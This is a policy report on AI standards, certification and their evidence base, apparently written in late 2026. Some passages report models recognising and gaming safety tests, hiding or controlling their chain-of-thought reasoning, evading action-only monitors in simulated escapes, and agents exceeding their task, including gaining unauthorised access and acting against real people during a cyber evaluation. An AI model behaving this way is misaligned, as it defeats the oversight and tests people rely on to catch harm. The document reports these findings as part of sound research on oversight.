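Others want a law that gives Britain powers over access. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a November report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists the lack of such powers among ten gaps in Britain's arrangements. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) reports that the government had already proposed a clause in a cybersecurity bill that would let it inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. Such a law would help with companies that have offices or many customers in Britain,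 but a foreign developer could delay its British launch, or its own government could forbid it to comply. Britain would then need market power, which leading through testing was supposed to make unnecessary.

The committee also hopes to use Britain's ability to bring countries together, and is collecting evidence on how Britain could secure a global convention on AI safety during its G20 presidency in 2027. A convention might protect access better than a British law, if the United States agreed to it.

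### What a security institute leaves out

When ministers renamed the British institute, they said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Its experts now study risks such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control. But many AI standards cover software like the systems councils use to handle benefits, and a test of hacking ability does little to show whether such a system treats disabled applicants fairly. The institute also has the money and the specialists, so it may be hard to recruit for other standards work.

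Specialisation is arguably sensible, because companies and universities can test for bias with ordinary data, whereas few outside government can safely test whether a model would help to make a weapon. Singapore covers more everyday problems, and the network lets countries share methods. But specialisation works only if somebody brings those methods from one country to another, and a local council in Britain has no obvious public body to ask for them.

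Cavanaugh and Camilleri want to widen the institute's mandate. Under their proposal, it would help testing firms become trusted suppliers. It would also set requirements for firms that check AI in critical infrastructure, and Britain's accreditation service would certify those that qualify. They acknowledge that this needs a political decision and warn against overstretching the technical staff. That risk seems real, because the people who could write these requirements also test new models.

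### Tests that stop working

The hardest objection to relying on tests is that an AI model may recognise one and behave better than it would elsewhere. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests*, reports that Chinese models went from almost no awareness of being tested to near the American level within a few months. DeepSeek's V4 Pro wrote in its reasoning that the scenario was probably fictional.

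The British institute has published the most direct evidence of the problem. On 2 December 2026 it reported on monitorability, the extent to which a monitor can catch an AI agent doing something wrong. The monitor is often a second model that reads the agent's actions and its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes while it works. The institute's May report, based on 25 expert interviews, covered how oversight might weaken. Institute staff then tracked the relevant properties in new models before release. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of these properties were weakening, some faster than they had expected.

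UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that models increasingly solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning, and that they have become better at controlling what their reasoning shows when testers ask them to. When testers told agents to escape from weak simulated enclosures, recent models more often got past a monitor that saw only their actions. The agents were following instructions, so the result shows what they can do but not what they would choose to do. The institute concluded that other methods cannot yet fully replace reading models' reasoning.

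OpenAI researchers Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* They studied how training affects a model's ability to reason without writing the reasoning down and its ability to control what its written reasoning shows. Better basic training and some design changes improved the first ability. Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, could increase the second, as could training on text written by other models. The researchers call both abilities imperfect proxies for monitorability, but they expect monitoring to become harder as models become more intelligent.

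Suppose a standard in 2027 required developers to use a monitor that had caught 95 of 100 planted sabotage attempts. If the agents in that trial wrote out their plans, the monitor could have passed easily. A later agent that plans without writing might get past it, yet the certificate would still show 95 out of 100. The standard would have to require developers to repeat the trial with every new agent, and the standards body would need to revise the trial when agents learned to recognise it.

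Such tests are difficult to run safely, even for an institute that hopes to teach others how to test. In August 2026 UK AISI disclosed that agents in one of its cyber evaluations had gone beyond their task and taken sustained action against real people. It paused its riskiest cyber tests, restricted internet access and introduced live monitoring. By 1 October it could resume most of its work, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

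Supporters can fairly reply that somebody has to discover when a test has stopped working, and that a government institute has less reason than a developer to keep quiet about it. Britain published both its incident and its evidence on monitoring. But only about six months separated the institute's May warning from its December results. Unlike SC 42, the network can revise its guidance about that quickly, which is a reason to keep the least settled methods out of the committee for a while.

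## How standards bodies turn safety and transparency into requirements

Most AI standards require a company to take certain decisions, write them down and keep the evidence, because an auditor can check these things in a few days. Few depend on the kind of testing that the British institute does. An auditor can find out whether a manager approved a risk assessment before the product went on sale, and whether the assessment covered the version customers now use, but cannot check whether the company is "safe". People who draft standards therefore have to find checks like these for each broad goal, and their choice of checks matters a great deal.

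### Risk in ISO/IEC 42001

ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2023), the text of ISO/IEC 42001, has seven clauses of requirements that follow ISO's template for management standards. Most of the risk requirements are in the planning clause. A company must set criteria for telling acceptable risks from unacceptable ones. It then looks for risks that could help or hinder its AI objectives, works out the possible consequences for itself, individuals and society, and estimates how likely they are. It compares the results with its criteria and decides which risks to deal with first. Repeated assessments should give "consistent, valid and comparable results".

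Next the company chooses controls, which are measures that change a risk. RiskProfs' *ISO 42001 Annex A Controls List* counts 38 standard controls in the annex, grouped under nine objectives and covering subjects such as data, suppliers and the assessment of a system's impact on people. The company does not have to adopt them all, but it must write a "statement of applicability" that justifies including or leaving out each one. Managers must also approve the plan and accept any remaining risk.

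The statement makes the standard auditable. If the company writes there that it checks its training data for errors, an auditor can ask to see the most recent check and speak to the person who did it.

ISO/IEC 42006 (ISO/IEC, 2025) sets rules for the outside bodies that certify companies, including how long an audit should take and when to suspend or withdraw a certificate. *ISO standard offers AI Management System template*, published by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, advises companies to use a certifier registered with their national accreditation body. Buyers should also check what a certificate covers, because the company decides what to include in its own management system. A firm that sells hiring software and a customer-service chatbot could include one and leave out the other.

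### Risk in the European draft

The European draft prEN 18228, *AI Risk Management*, instead follows product safety methods and borrows several definitions from medical device standards. JTC 21 sent it out for public enquiry in May 2026. The German comment period ended on 11 November, according to DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026), and CEN plans to publish the standard in March 2027, so the text may still change.

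The draft defines risk as EN 18286 does, as the likelihood and severity of harm to people. It explicitly does not cover managing the risks that organisations themselves face. JTC 21 seems to have settled on this late. ETUC (2026) reported in February that the committee had finished a draft in December but was still getting a revised scope approved, and its summary mentioned impacts on organisations as well as individuals.

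The draft's broad idea of harm includes any "interference" with a fundamental right, meaning an impairment of the protection that the right provides, whether or not the person affected loses anything. If software marks down an applicant because of her age, it interferes with her right to equal treatment even if she would have missed the shortlist anyway and never finds out. The draft also counts people as potentially vulnerable if their livelihood depends on a system's decisions or if they have recently lost a job, which describes many of the people a hiring tool ranks.

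A note in ISO/IEC 42001 allows an organisation to use the product-safety definition of risk if that suits its sector. This is optional, and an organisation that instead defines risk in terms of its own objectives can hold the same certificate.

### From harm to record in a hiring tool

Suppose the Dutch company that sells hiring software trains its model on past hiring decisions, and the model learns to mark down applicants with employment gaps. Many of these applicants have been ill or have cared for children. The table covers the main steps in prEN 18228, though not in the draft's order, and its answers are invented.

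| Step | What the company records | What an auditor can check |
|---|---|---|
| Intended purpose and foreseeable misuse | The tool ranks applicants for a recruiter, who may read only the top of the list | Whether the manual and the sales brochure describe the same use |
| Hazard and harm | The model penalises gaps, which puts people who were ill or caring for children at a disadvantage | What evidence the company used, and whether it asked anyone affected |
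| Limit for acceptable risk | Applicants with a gap must reach the shortlist at least 90 per cent as often as others | Whether the company set the limit before it saw the results |
| Control | Engineers remove employment dates and retrain the model | Whether customers have the retrained version |
| Test | The shortlisting rates of both groups, before and after | The test plan, the data and the number of applicants |
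| Remaining risk | A manager accepts it and gives reasons | The signature, the date and the manager's authority |
| After sale | Staff review complaints and repeat the test every six months | The latest review and what the company did about it |

The AI Act puts changes to the design first, then protective measures, and only then information and training for users, so a warning in the manual comes last, even though it would have been cheaper for the company. The company also has to repeat the test after changing the design. Removing the dates may achieve very little, because a model can often infer a career gap from an applicant's graduation year and total experience.

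In the first test, 30 per cent of applicants without a gap reached the shortlist, compared with 18 per cent of those with one, a ratio of 0.60. After retraining, the rates were 29 and 27 per cent, and the ratio rose to 0.93, above the company's minimum of 0.90.

An auditor should still ask how many applicants the test included. With 1,000 in each group, a measured ratio of 0.93 has a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 0.81 to 1.07. The company would need roughly 17,000 in each group to rule out a true ratio below 0.90. Either test would satisfy a clause that only required a report. A risk management standard therefore needs a good test-method standard alongside it, and there is no agreed test-method standard for fairness in hiring.

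### Who decides how much harm is acceptable

The company set the limit of 0.90. The draft requires providers to set "objective criteria" for acceptable risk but does not specify the levels. It defines acceptable risk as the level accepted in a given context "based on the current values of society", and a software company has no obvious way to measure those values. Annexes give guidance on evidence and fundamental rights. The draft also distinguishes absolute rights, which nobody may limit, from qualified rights, which the law sometimes allows others to limit. For example, an airport may check the backgrounds of applicants for security jobs, although this intrudes on their privacy.

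JTC 21 could have set a numerical threshold, as American agencies did in 1978 when they adopted a rule of thumb for hiring. They would generally treat a group's selection rate as evidence of discrimination if it was less than four-fifths of the highest group's rate. Under that rule, the first version of the Dutch tool fails and the second passes, and any employer can do the calculation. Wasi, Islam and colleagues (2026) note in *Position* that an Indian framework for assessing fairness also includes thresholds.

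But setting a number means choosing what to measure, and measures of fairness can conflict. Suppose 50 per cent of applicants in one group are qualified for a job, and 20 per cent in another. A tool that shortlists exactly the qualified people makes no mistakes, so it passes any test that compares error rates. It fails the four-fifths rule badly, because the second group's selection rate is only two-fifths of the first's. Wasi and colleagues accept that no definition of fairness is universally correct. They want developers to report at least one overall measure and one that compares groups, and to document why they chose them. This gives buyers more information, but somebody still has to decide whether the figures are good enough.

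Lawmakers could have decided how much risk to allow, and they argued about the wording. The Commission's original proposal for the EU AI Act required companies to reduce risks "as far as possible". Fraser and Bello y Villarino (2023) considered this unworkable, especially if courts read it narrowly. They preferred the European Parliament's amendments, which allowed for reasonableness and for weighing costs against benefits, and were more open about the value judgements involved. The final Act requires the remaining risk to be "acceptable". *Risk reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act* interprets this through an older principle of safety law, that companies must reduce risks until they are "as low as reasonably practicable". The principle helps to decide when a company has done enough about a known problem, but it gives less guidance on trade-offs such as how many job applicants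 an employer may unfairly reject to save an hour of a recruiter's time.

Letting the company set the limit has advantages. A reasonable limit for software that ranks surgeons may be wrong for software that ranks warehouse staff, and a committee would need years to agree on both. ISO 14971, the risk standard for medical devices, also leaves the limit to the manufacturer. However, outside bodies review most medical devices that carry more than a low risk, whereas providers of hiring software assess their own systems. The Dutch company would set the limit, run the test and declare the result, and an inspector might see the file only after a complaint. Engineers also have long experience of comparing physical injuries, but *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards* points out that before the AI Act nobody had used harmonised standards and the CE mark to attest to compliance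 with fundamental rights.

ISO/IEC 42001 leaves companies freer still, since it doesn't say whose values their criteria should reflect.

### Four kinds of transparency

Transparency can mean explaining a system to its users, documenting it for buyers and regulators, logging what it does, or marking its output. Each requires different evidence, so standards bodies address them in separate texts.

IEEE 7001, a standard the engineers' association approved in 2021, includes requirements for explaining autonomous systems to users, with levels from 0 to 5. At level 1, users get documentation that explains in general how the system works, with examples. Level 2 adds interactive training. At level 3, a user can ask why the system just did something and get a short, immediate answer. At level 4, the user can ask what it would do in another situation. At level 5, the system explains itself continuously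 and adapts to what the user needs to know.

For the hiring tool, a tester could check level 3 by clicking on an applicant's name and seeing whether reasons appear. It is much harder to check that those are the real reasons, because a language model can write a plausible explanation that has little to do with how the software ranked the applicants. IEEE also let others decide which level a product needs, so a customer who wants level 3 has to put it in the contract.

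ISO/IEC 12792 (2025) is a standard for documenting AI systems. It names and defines the information that someone might want about a system, and sorts it by whether it describes the context, the system as a whole, the model or the data. A hospital comparing two suppliers can ask both to fill in the same headings, but the standard does not oblige them to do so. Wasi and colleagues want to go further, with labels in a common format that software can read and compare. They cite the lists of components that now accompany much commercial software, which became common largely because the American government required suppliers to provide them.

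CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, the draft prEN 18229-1, covers only logging. JTC 21 originally planned to include transparency and human oversight, but left them out of the version it sent to enquiry in May 2026. A system must be able to record events automatically throughout its life. Events can be changes in the input or in the system's accuracy or security, as well as expected changes that fail to happen. The logs should reveal when the system presents a risk and help the provider and the customer monitor the system.

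The draft gives inspectors a way to check whether a system is "traceable". They should be able to reconstruct enough of what the system did from the logs alone to confirm that it was the version the company put on the market and that the customer used it for its intended purpose. For the hiring tool, the company would probably have to log the model version, the employer's criteria, each ranking and any change a recruiter made.

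The Act requires the company to keep the logs for at least six months. If the harm is irreversible, the draft extends this until someone could have identified the harm and traced its cause. An applicant who lost out on a job may learn a year later that others had the same experience, so six months would be too short. The drawback for the applicant is that their details stay in the company's files for longer. The draft's clause on protecting logs and privacy will be very important here, because a company needs some record of age to check for age discrimination.

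The draft relies on an international standard, ISO/IEC 24970, for part of its content. SC 42 (2024) limited that standard to common capabilities and a model for the information in a log. An American supplier could therefore use the same log format everywhere and change which events it records for Europe.

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which Adobe, Microsoft, the BBC and others founded in 2021, publishes a voluntary specification that can be used to mark AI-generated content. A program that follows it attaches a signed record to a file. The record can state that an AI model made the picture and list later edits. The signature also covers a digital fingerprint of the file, which no longer matches if someone alters the picture without updating the record. A screenshot does not carry the record, so a missing record proves nothing about a picture's origin. An intact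 record shows where a picture came from, but not whether it is truthful.

China made labels on AI-generated content compulsory on 1 September 2025 through the national standard GB 45438. A visible label must state that AI generated or synthesised the content. On a picture, the height of the letters must be at least 5 per cent of the length of the shorter side, or 54 pixels on a 1920 by 1080 image. On a video, the label must appear for at least two seconds. Audio must include a spoken notice or a rhythm that spells "AI" in Morse code. Services must also add a hidden label to the file's metadata that identifies the provider, though it can be lost when someone copies the content.

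Anyone can check the 5 per cent rule with a ruler. Committees can agree on such numbers fairly easily because choosing 4 or 6 per cent instead would make little difference, whereas the exact limit on unfair rejections matters more. The AI Act also requires machine-readable marks on AI-generated content but does not name a format. The European Commission turned to a voluntary code of practice to help companies comply.

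### What fills the gap for frontier models

Formal standards are least developed for frontier models, the general-purpose models at or near the highest level of capability at a given time. Their developers can get an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, but the standard contains no test for whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. SC 42 has considered a standard on large language models, but ISO/IEC's *Standard Framework for Evaluation, Ethical Use, and Interoperability of Large Language Models* was still at the proposal stage in December 2025. Its scope includes testing, ethics, bias and interoperability, which looks too broad for one document.

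The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is the nearest thing to a standard. Its safety chapter has ten commitments for developers of the most capable models. Signatories must examine at least four risks: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. They must also define in advance which levels of risk they will accept, describe their approach in a written framework, and report serious incidents.

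The Code's eighth commitment turns a vague goal, that somebody should be responsible for managing serious risks, into more definite duties. DG CNECT's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a report from the Commission's digital department, explains that a developer must assign responsibility for overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring those who own it, and giving assurance that the arrangements work. In practice, these four responsibilities might go to a board committee, the head of research, a chief risk officer and an internal auditor. The developer must also give these people enough staff, money, information and computing power, and promote a "healthy risk culture". An inspector can ask who holds each responsibility, but culture is much harder to inspect. The report offers priorities for all three duties but a detailed checklist only for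 the division of responsibilities, where it found the greatest need for clarification.

The Commission describes codes of practice and harmonised standards as similar tools, but signing the Code does not give developers a presumption of conformity. Under the Act, developers may rely on the Code to show compliance until a harmonised standard exists. The Commission has not yet requested one.

In the United States, documents that outsiders cannot check partly fill the gap. The White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August 2026, but CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported in September that the text had not been published. The advocacy group ARI (2026) complained that the administration was regularly preventing releases on "unspecified criteria". A developer may be able to learn these criteria privately, but a start-up,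 a foreign regulator or a court cannot. The White House and some leading companies later released the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, which is public. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, welcomes it as a step towards a standard for self-regulation but notes that it leaves other questions open.

### The safety framework, from company policy to draft standard

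Of all company practices, the published safety framework has come closest to becoming a formal standard. Anthropic issued the first in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed within nine months. In a framework, a company names dangerous capabilities in advance, says how it will test for them, and promises specific safeguards if a model has them. For example, it might promise stricter protection against theft if tests show that a model would substantially help a novice make a biological weapon.

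At the Seoul summit in May 2024, governments persuaded 16 companies to promise frontier safety frameworks. Twelve companies published one, and *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed them against 65 weighted criteria to establish what each company had committed to. This took a research project because the companies had no common format and could word their promises as loosely as they liked.

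Industry then began to settle on common terms. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading developers, published a brief on the components of safety frameworks in November 2024 and a technical report on risks and thresholds in June 2025. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (2025), a comparison by researchers from Oxford, the AI Standards Hub, the Standards Council of Canada and other organisations, examined how company frameworks and international risk standards could strengthen each other. The two are complementary. A framework sets out what a company will do if a model can carry out a cyberattack, a risk that ISO/IEC 42001 does not mention. The standard requires internal audits and corrective action, without which a framework may be only a statement of intent.

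Legislators gave the frameworks legal force in 2025. In July, the EU's Code required signatories to have a framework, and in September California passed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. The law requires a developer with annual revenues above $500 million to publish a framework if it has trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The developer must follow its published framework and explain any major change within 30 days. The state can seek up to $1 million for each violation. New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws.

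SB 53 makes little use of standards. A framework must describe how the company approaches "incorporating national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices". The law names no standard and does not require the company to follow any, so a developer that incorporates very little might comply by describing that honestly. The law also does not set an acceptable level of risk. The company sets its own limit, as with the hiring tool under prEN 18228, and the law requires it to publish that limit and keep to it.

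As a result, a company that promises less faces less risk of action by the attorney general. ARI therefore wants Congress to hold every published framework to minimum federal standards. In *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) warn that fixing requirements while the technology is changing this fast may lock in ones that don't work, but that delay leaves the public exposed. They support SB 53's approach, which trusts developers to design their own practices while public bodies verify their claims, and they hope the evidence will lead to better rules. That depends on California building up its capacity to assess models, which they say it still has to do.

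The practice reached a standards committee in June 2026, when ANSI's *Help Shape Standards for Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) invited companies, officials, academics and civil society to join INCITS 594, a project to develop a framework for managing the risks peculiar to frontier AI across their life cycle. The Frontier Model Forum's director, Chris Meserole, endorsed it. If ANSI approves the result as an American national standard, it will be one of the "national standards" that SB 53 requires developers to address in their frameworks. Developers would then have to explain how they use a standard that grew out of their own policies. That could still be an improvement if the committee turns promises into requirements backed by evidence, but little beyond the wording will change if it only records what companies already do.

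Incident reporting is developing in a similar way but is less advanced. The Frontier Model Forum (2026) published a brief in May that distinguished sharing information among developers from reporting incidents to governments, and argued for tying each mechanism to specific impacts. Laws and codes already set deadlines. SB 53 gives a developer 15 days to report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services, and 24 hours to alert an authority if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Signatories of the EU Code have two to 15 days, depending on the harm. For high-risk systems such as hiring tools, *prEN 18286*, the draft European standard on quality management, already had a clause on reporting serious incidents, but there is no formal standard of this kind for frontier developers.

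A developer's reporting duties depend mostly on how the law defines an incident. Under SB 53, a loss of control over a model counts as a critical incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. It also counts if a model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, but only if this happens outside tests designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. An agent that broke into another company's database without hurting anyone could fall outside both categories. Ziosi and colleagues note that models have already gained unauthorised access to external databases, and say California still needs better reporting of serious incidents.

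## Whether meeting the standards makes AI safer

Supporters of AI standards expect them to spread good practice to companies that would not have developed it themselves, and to give outsiders something definite to check. BSI's head of health and safety argues in *Management standards and certification proven to significantly increase performance throughout an organisation* (2022) that the improvements that follow from an auditor's "fresh pair of eyes" matter more than the certificate. Critics answer that auditors mostly see documents, so a certificate may reassure buyers about a product that nobody has examined. *OHSAS 18001 certification and work accidents* (Heras-Saizarbitoria, Boiral and colleagues, 2019) describes research suggesting that companies under outside pressure often adopt such standards to look responsible and change little inside.

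Supporters and critics agree on how a standard is meant to make AI safer. A company adopts it, its staff change how they work, and fewer people come to harm. Critics think this process often fails. Staff may write procedures for the auditor and carry on as before, or they may faithfully follow procedures that don't address the real danger.

There is little evidence on AI, partly because accredited certification to ISO/IEC 42001 began only in 2024 and 2025, as *LAAF* (2026) notes. The best evidence comes from workplace safety, where many employers hold certificates to OHSAS 18001 or its 2018 successor, ISO 45001, and governments count injuries at certified and uncertified employers alike. Like ISO/IEC 42001, both standards set out how an organisation should manage risks but don't set a level of safety it must reach.

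### Certified workplaces and their injuries

Comparisons between certified workplaces and others are prone to selection bias, because employers choose whether to seek a certificate. Suppose certified factories have 6 injuries a year per 1,000 workers and other factories have 9. That difference could exist even if certification prevented no injuries, because careful managers may be both better at preventing injuries and more likely to seek a certificate.

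Studies of factory certification usually account for existing differences in safety by matching certified factories with similar uncertified ones and comparing how the two groups' injury rates changed, a method known as difference-in-differences. If injuries per 1,000 workers fell from 8 to 6 in the certified factories and from 10 to 9 in the others, the rates fell by 25 per cent and 10 per cent. The estimated effect of certification would then be a reduction of about 17 per cent (1 − 0.75/0.90), half the 33 per cent gap between the groups' final rates.

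Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel (2024), in *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?*, applied this method to American workplaces, using certifiers' records from 1995 to 2016 and official injury data. They estimated that OHSAS 18001 certification reduced injuries and illnesses by 20 per cent. They also found that workplaces that were already safer were more likely to get certified. According to Bureau Veritas, a company that sells certification, each additional case of injury or illness was associated with a 21 per cent lower probability of adopting a safety management system within two years.

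Danish evidence suggests that BSI, which also sells certification, was premature in writing that this research could "conclusively prove" the benefits of such a standard. *Effectiveness of OHSAS 18001 in reducing accidents at work* (Dyreborg, Vester Thorsen and colleagues, 2024) compared 805 certified workplaces with 12,297 similar ones between 2010 and 2018. The certified group's risk of severe accidents was already 14 per cent lower two years before certification, and 15 per cent lower three years afterwards. Either safer workplaces had applied, or workplaces had improved while preparing for their first audit. If preparation explains the gap, the standard did help, but before the period in which the researchers looked for an effect.

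In Spain, Heras-Saizarbitoria and colleagues analysed a government survey of 5,147 firms. Certified firms reported 54 minor accidents per 1,000 employees, against 62 in the others, and fewer serious accidents. They also reported more deaths, 0.59 per 1,000 employees against 0.05, and this was the only statistically significant difference. These raw figures make certification look worse than it is, because certificates were more common in industries with more accidents. The American finding is compatible with this, since dangerous industries may seek certificates more often while the safer firms within each industry are the most likely to get them.

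Korean evidence suggests that meeting a standard may improve conduct without reducing harm. *The consequences of ISO 45001* (Joo and Baek, 2023) compared 652 certified factories with 652 others, matched by size, whether they had a safety department and whether they held an older Korean certificate. The certified factories scored higher on managers' leadership, workers' participation and the place of safety in daily business, though by less than 0.2 points on five-point scales. They also averaged 27 per cent fewer injuries, but chance could explain a gap of that size in this sample, and deaths did not differ significantly either. The study used only one survey, so it could not show whether the certified factories had improved over time.

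Certification seems to be associated with better conduct in other fields. Uhrenholdt Madsen, Vester Thorsen and colleagues (2022) surveyed 4,202 Danish workplaces and found that certified employers did more of several kinds of safety work. But employers that already did more safety work may have been more likely to apply for certification.

The results from Canada are more favourable, though they depend on which injuries researchers count. Several provinces run a certification scheme called the Certificate of Recognition. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of an Occupational Health and Safety Management System Certification* (McLeod and Macpherson, 2024) compared 14,377 certified firms in Alberta with 11,338 matched firms. Injuries that kept people off work fell by 14 per cent more in the certified firms. Disabling injuries, which in Alberta also include those where the employer finds the injured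 person lighter work, fell by only 3 per cent more. Some certified employers may therefore have become better at finding lighter work for injured people but not much better at preventing injuries. The American results don't show this pattern, since cases that led to a job transfer or restricted duties fell by 24 per cent.

The same scheme had a larger effect in Ontario, where Macpherson et al. matched 346 certified firms with 310 others. Injuries that kept people off work fell by 28 per cent more in the certified firms, but the researchers found no effect outside construction. They also warned that the construction firms may have differed in ways the data did not capture. For example, matching on size and industry would not account for a firm hiring a new safety director who both applies for the certificate and replaces old scaffolding.

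A newer Ontario programme pays rebates to employers that complete safety plans. *Evaluating a new voluntary occupational health and safety management system program* (Sivaraj, Macpherson and McLeod, 2026) followed 1,680 participating firms through the pandemic and found no significant overall effect. With COVID-19 claims excluded, injuries fell by 9 per cent more in the first group of firms to enrol than in similar firms, and by 11 per cent more in the second group. Manufacturers benefited most, and healthcare employers did not benefit.

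Quality and environmental standards have weaker results. Levine and Toffel (2010), in *Quality Management and Job Quality*, studied a matched sample of nearly 1,000 Californian companies. Injury rates fell slightly in those that adopted ISO 9001, the general quality standard, but the total cost of injuries did not. *The impact of ISO 14001 on corporate environmental performance* followed 66 Swedish manufacturers with an environmental management system and 50 without one over 12 years. It allowed for improvements made before adoption and found no significant difference in any of six areas, although a sample this small could easily miss a modest effect. Boiral et al., who reviewed the research on ISO 14001, thought the studies' similar aims and methods tended to produce optimistic results.

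Certification to a safety standard therefore probably prevents some injuries in some industries. Where it works, the reduction is perhaps a tenth to a fifth. Certification is more reliable as a sign that an employer was already careful, which helps buyers choose between suppliers. It would lose much of this value if a government required every company to get certified, because careless companies would hold certificates too.

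### The PIP breast implants

Averages can hide cases in which a certificate gave no protection. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) sold breast implants around the world until the French regulator suspended them in 2010. *Skin deep*, a medical case report, reports that investigators found unauthorised industrial-grade silicone inside inferior shells, which made the implants more likely to rupture. PIP nevertheless held a valid European certificate for its quality system from the German certifier TÜV Rheinland.

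European law required TÜV Rheinland to assess this quality system, examine the design file for the implants and make regular visits. It did not generally require the certifier to test finished implants, inspect purchase records or arrive without warning. The design file named an approved medical gel, and PIP's staff hid the evidence of the cheap silicone before the auditors came. TÜV Rheinland announced all eight of the visits it made between 1998 and 2008. A German patient who sued the certifier argued that delivery notes and invoices would have exposed the fraud.

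In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in her case that certifiers had no general duty to make such checks, but had to act if they had evidence that a device might break the rules. In 2021 a Paris appeal court found that TÜV Rheinland had been negligent. The EU's current, stricter rules for medical devices require certifiers to visit makers of such implants unannounced at least once every five years and to test samples.

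Critics can fairly say that PIP's certificate helped a dangerous product reach patients, because the company could not legally have sold the implants in Europe without it. Supporters can reply that a determined fraudster will defeat most inspections, and that lawmakers fixed the weakness by adding checks on the product.

An AI company could commit the same fraud more easily, because it would have no physical materials to hide. It could show the auditor a carefully tested version of its hiring model and give customers a cheaper one. An auditor could catch this by opening an ordinary customer account, submitting test applications without notice and comparing the rankings with the company's records. Management-system audits don't normally include this kind of test.

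### Evidence from AI audits, disclosure and certificates

New York City's experience with bias audits concerns the first step, whether companies adopt a requirement at all. Since July 2023, the city's Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to have them audited every year for race and gender bias. Employers must publish the results and post a notice for applicants, but they may keep using a tool that did badly.

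For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices, so fewer than 5 per cent of the employers had published an audit. This does not show how many broke the law, because employers have considerable discretion in deciding whether the law covers their software, and an outsider cannot distinguish an employer that ignores the law from one that it does not cover. An employer whose audit turned out badly also has a reason to decide that it never needed one. Gerchick et al. (2025) looked for every public audit report available by early November 2024 and found only 44.

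Enforcement has also been weak. AI Audits USA's *Local Law 144 statistics* reports that New York State Comptroller auditors found at least 17 possible violations among 32 companies where the city's own department had found one. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) advises employers not to assume that an existing audit meets the law's requirements. Consumer Reports' *NYC Algorithmic Transparency Law is Falling Short of Its Goals* concluded that job seekers could not be expected to find or use the published information. None of this research measured whether hiring became fairer, but it does show that a requirement achieves little if companies can decide for themselves that it does not apply and officials rarely check.

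The Foundation Model Transparency Index measures conduct, specifically how much developers disclose about their models. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies on 100 indicators. The average score rose from 37 points in 2023 to 58 in 2024, after the researchers began asking companies to submit their own reports. It then fell to 40, according to FoxxeLabs' *Stanford AI Index 2026* (2026), which calls the drop a collapse.

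Developers may well have become more secretive, but part of the fall comes from changes to the index. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) made several indicators stricter and scored DeepSeek, Alibaba, xAI and Midjourney for the first time. The index also doesn't measure safety, since a developer could score well by openly admitting that it does little testing. The results do suggest that public scoring alone does not keep companies disclosing more each year. According to Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026), recent laws and voluntary commitments increasingly call for developers to share information privately, which an index of public documents would miss.

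Research on ISO/IEC 42001 has barely begun. *CORTEX* (2025) cites two studies, one in logistics and one in healthcare, that reported gains in resilience, reputation and customer trust after organisations adopted the standard. These gains do not measure harm to other people, and a misleading certificate would increase customers' trust just as much.

*CEDAR-42001* (2026) uses 159 questions derived from the standard to assess separately whether an organisation meets each requirement and how mature the practice behind it is. In a trial on an invented organisation, 90 per cent of the items conformed to the standard, but only 34 per cent of those earned a high rating for assurance. Because the data were invented, the result does not show how common such weaknesses are, but it illustrates how supporters and critics could both find evidence for their view in the same company.

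*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) makes a more modest case for the certificate. A certified company whose AI system can take actions, and not only give answers, must at least have written that down in its risk assessment. This could help a court or regulator establish what the company knew. But nobody seems to have compared certified AI companies with similar uncertified ones to see whose systems cause less harm.

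### Whether frontier models are different

Sceptics can argue that even excellent results from factories would provide little evidence about frontier models. A factory manager generally knows what injures people and can see within a year or two whether a new guard on a machine has helped. Frontier developers are trying to prevent some events that have never happened, and their tests are immature. Unlike a metal press, a model may also detect that it is being tested and behave better than it otherwise would. An honest AI company could therefore pass on misleading test results without knowing it, whereas PIP's managers had to deceive their auditors.

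It is also hard to learn whether a standard works when the events it is meant to prevent are rare. Suppose that 12 developers each have a 1 per cent chance a year of causing a catastrophe, and that certification would halve it. The chance of ten years without a catastrophe would be about 30 per cent without certification (0.99¹²⁰) and 55 per cent with it (0.995¹²⁰). Ten years without a catastrophe would therefore be only weak evidence that certification had helped.

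The difference from factories is therefore real for catastrophes, but it is smaller for lesser failures, such as an agent using a password it was not given, because these happen often enough to count. Developers can learn from them much as factories learn from near misses, if staff notice and record them.

Supporters of process standards reply that good procedures matter most when performance tests are lacking. If nobody can predict what an agent will do, it makes sense to take precautions such as limiting its access and having a quick way to stop it, like those in the American guidance on incidents. Auditors can already check for these precautions. An agent that can connect only to approved addresses will find it harder to send stolen data elsewhere, however it behaved in testing.

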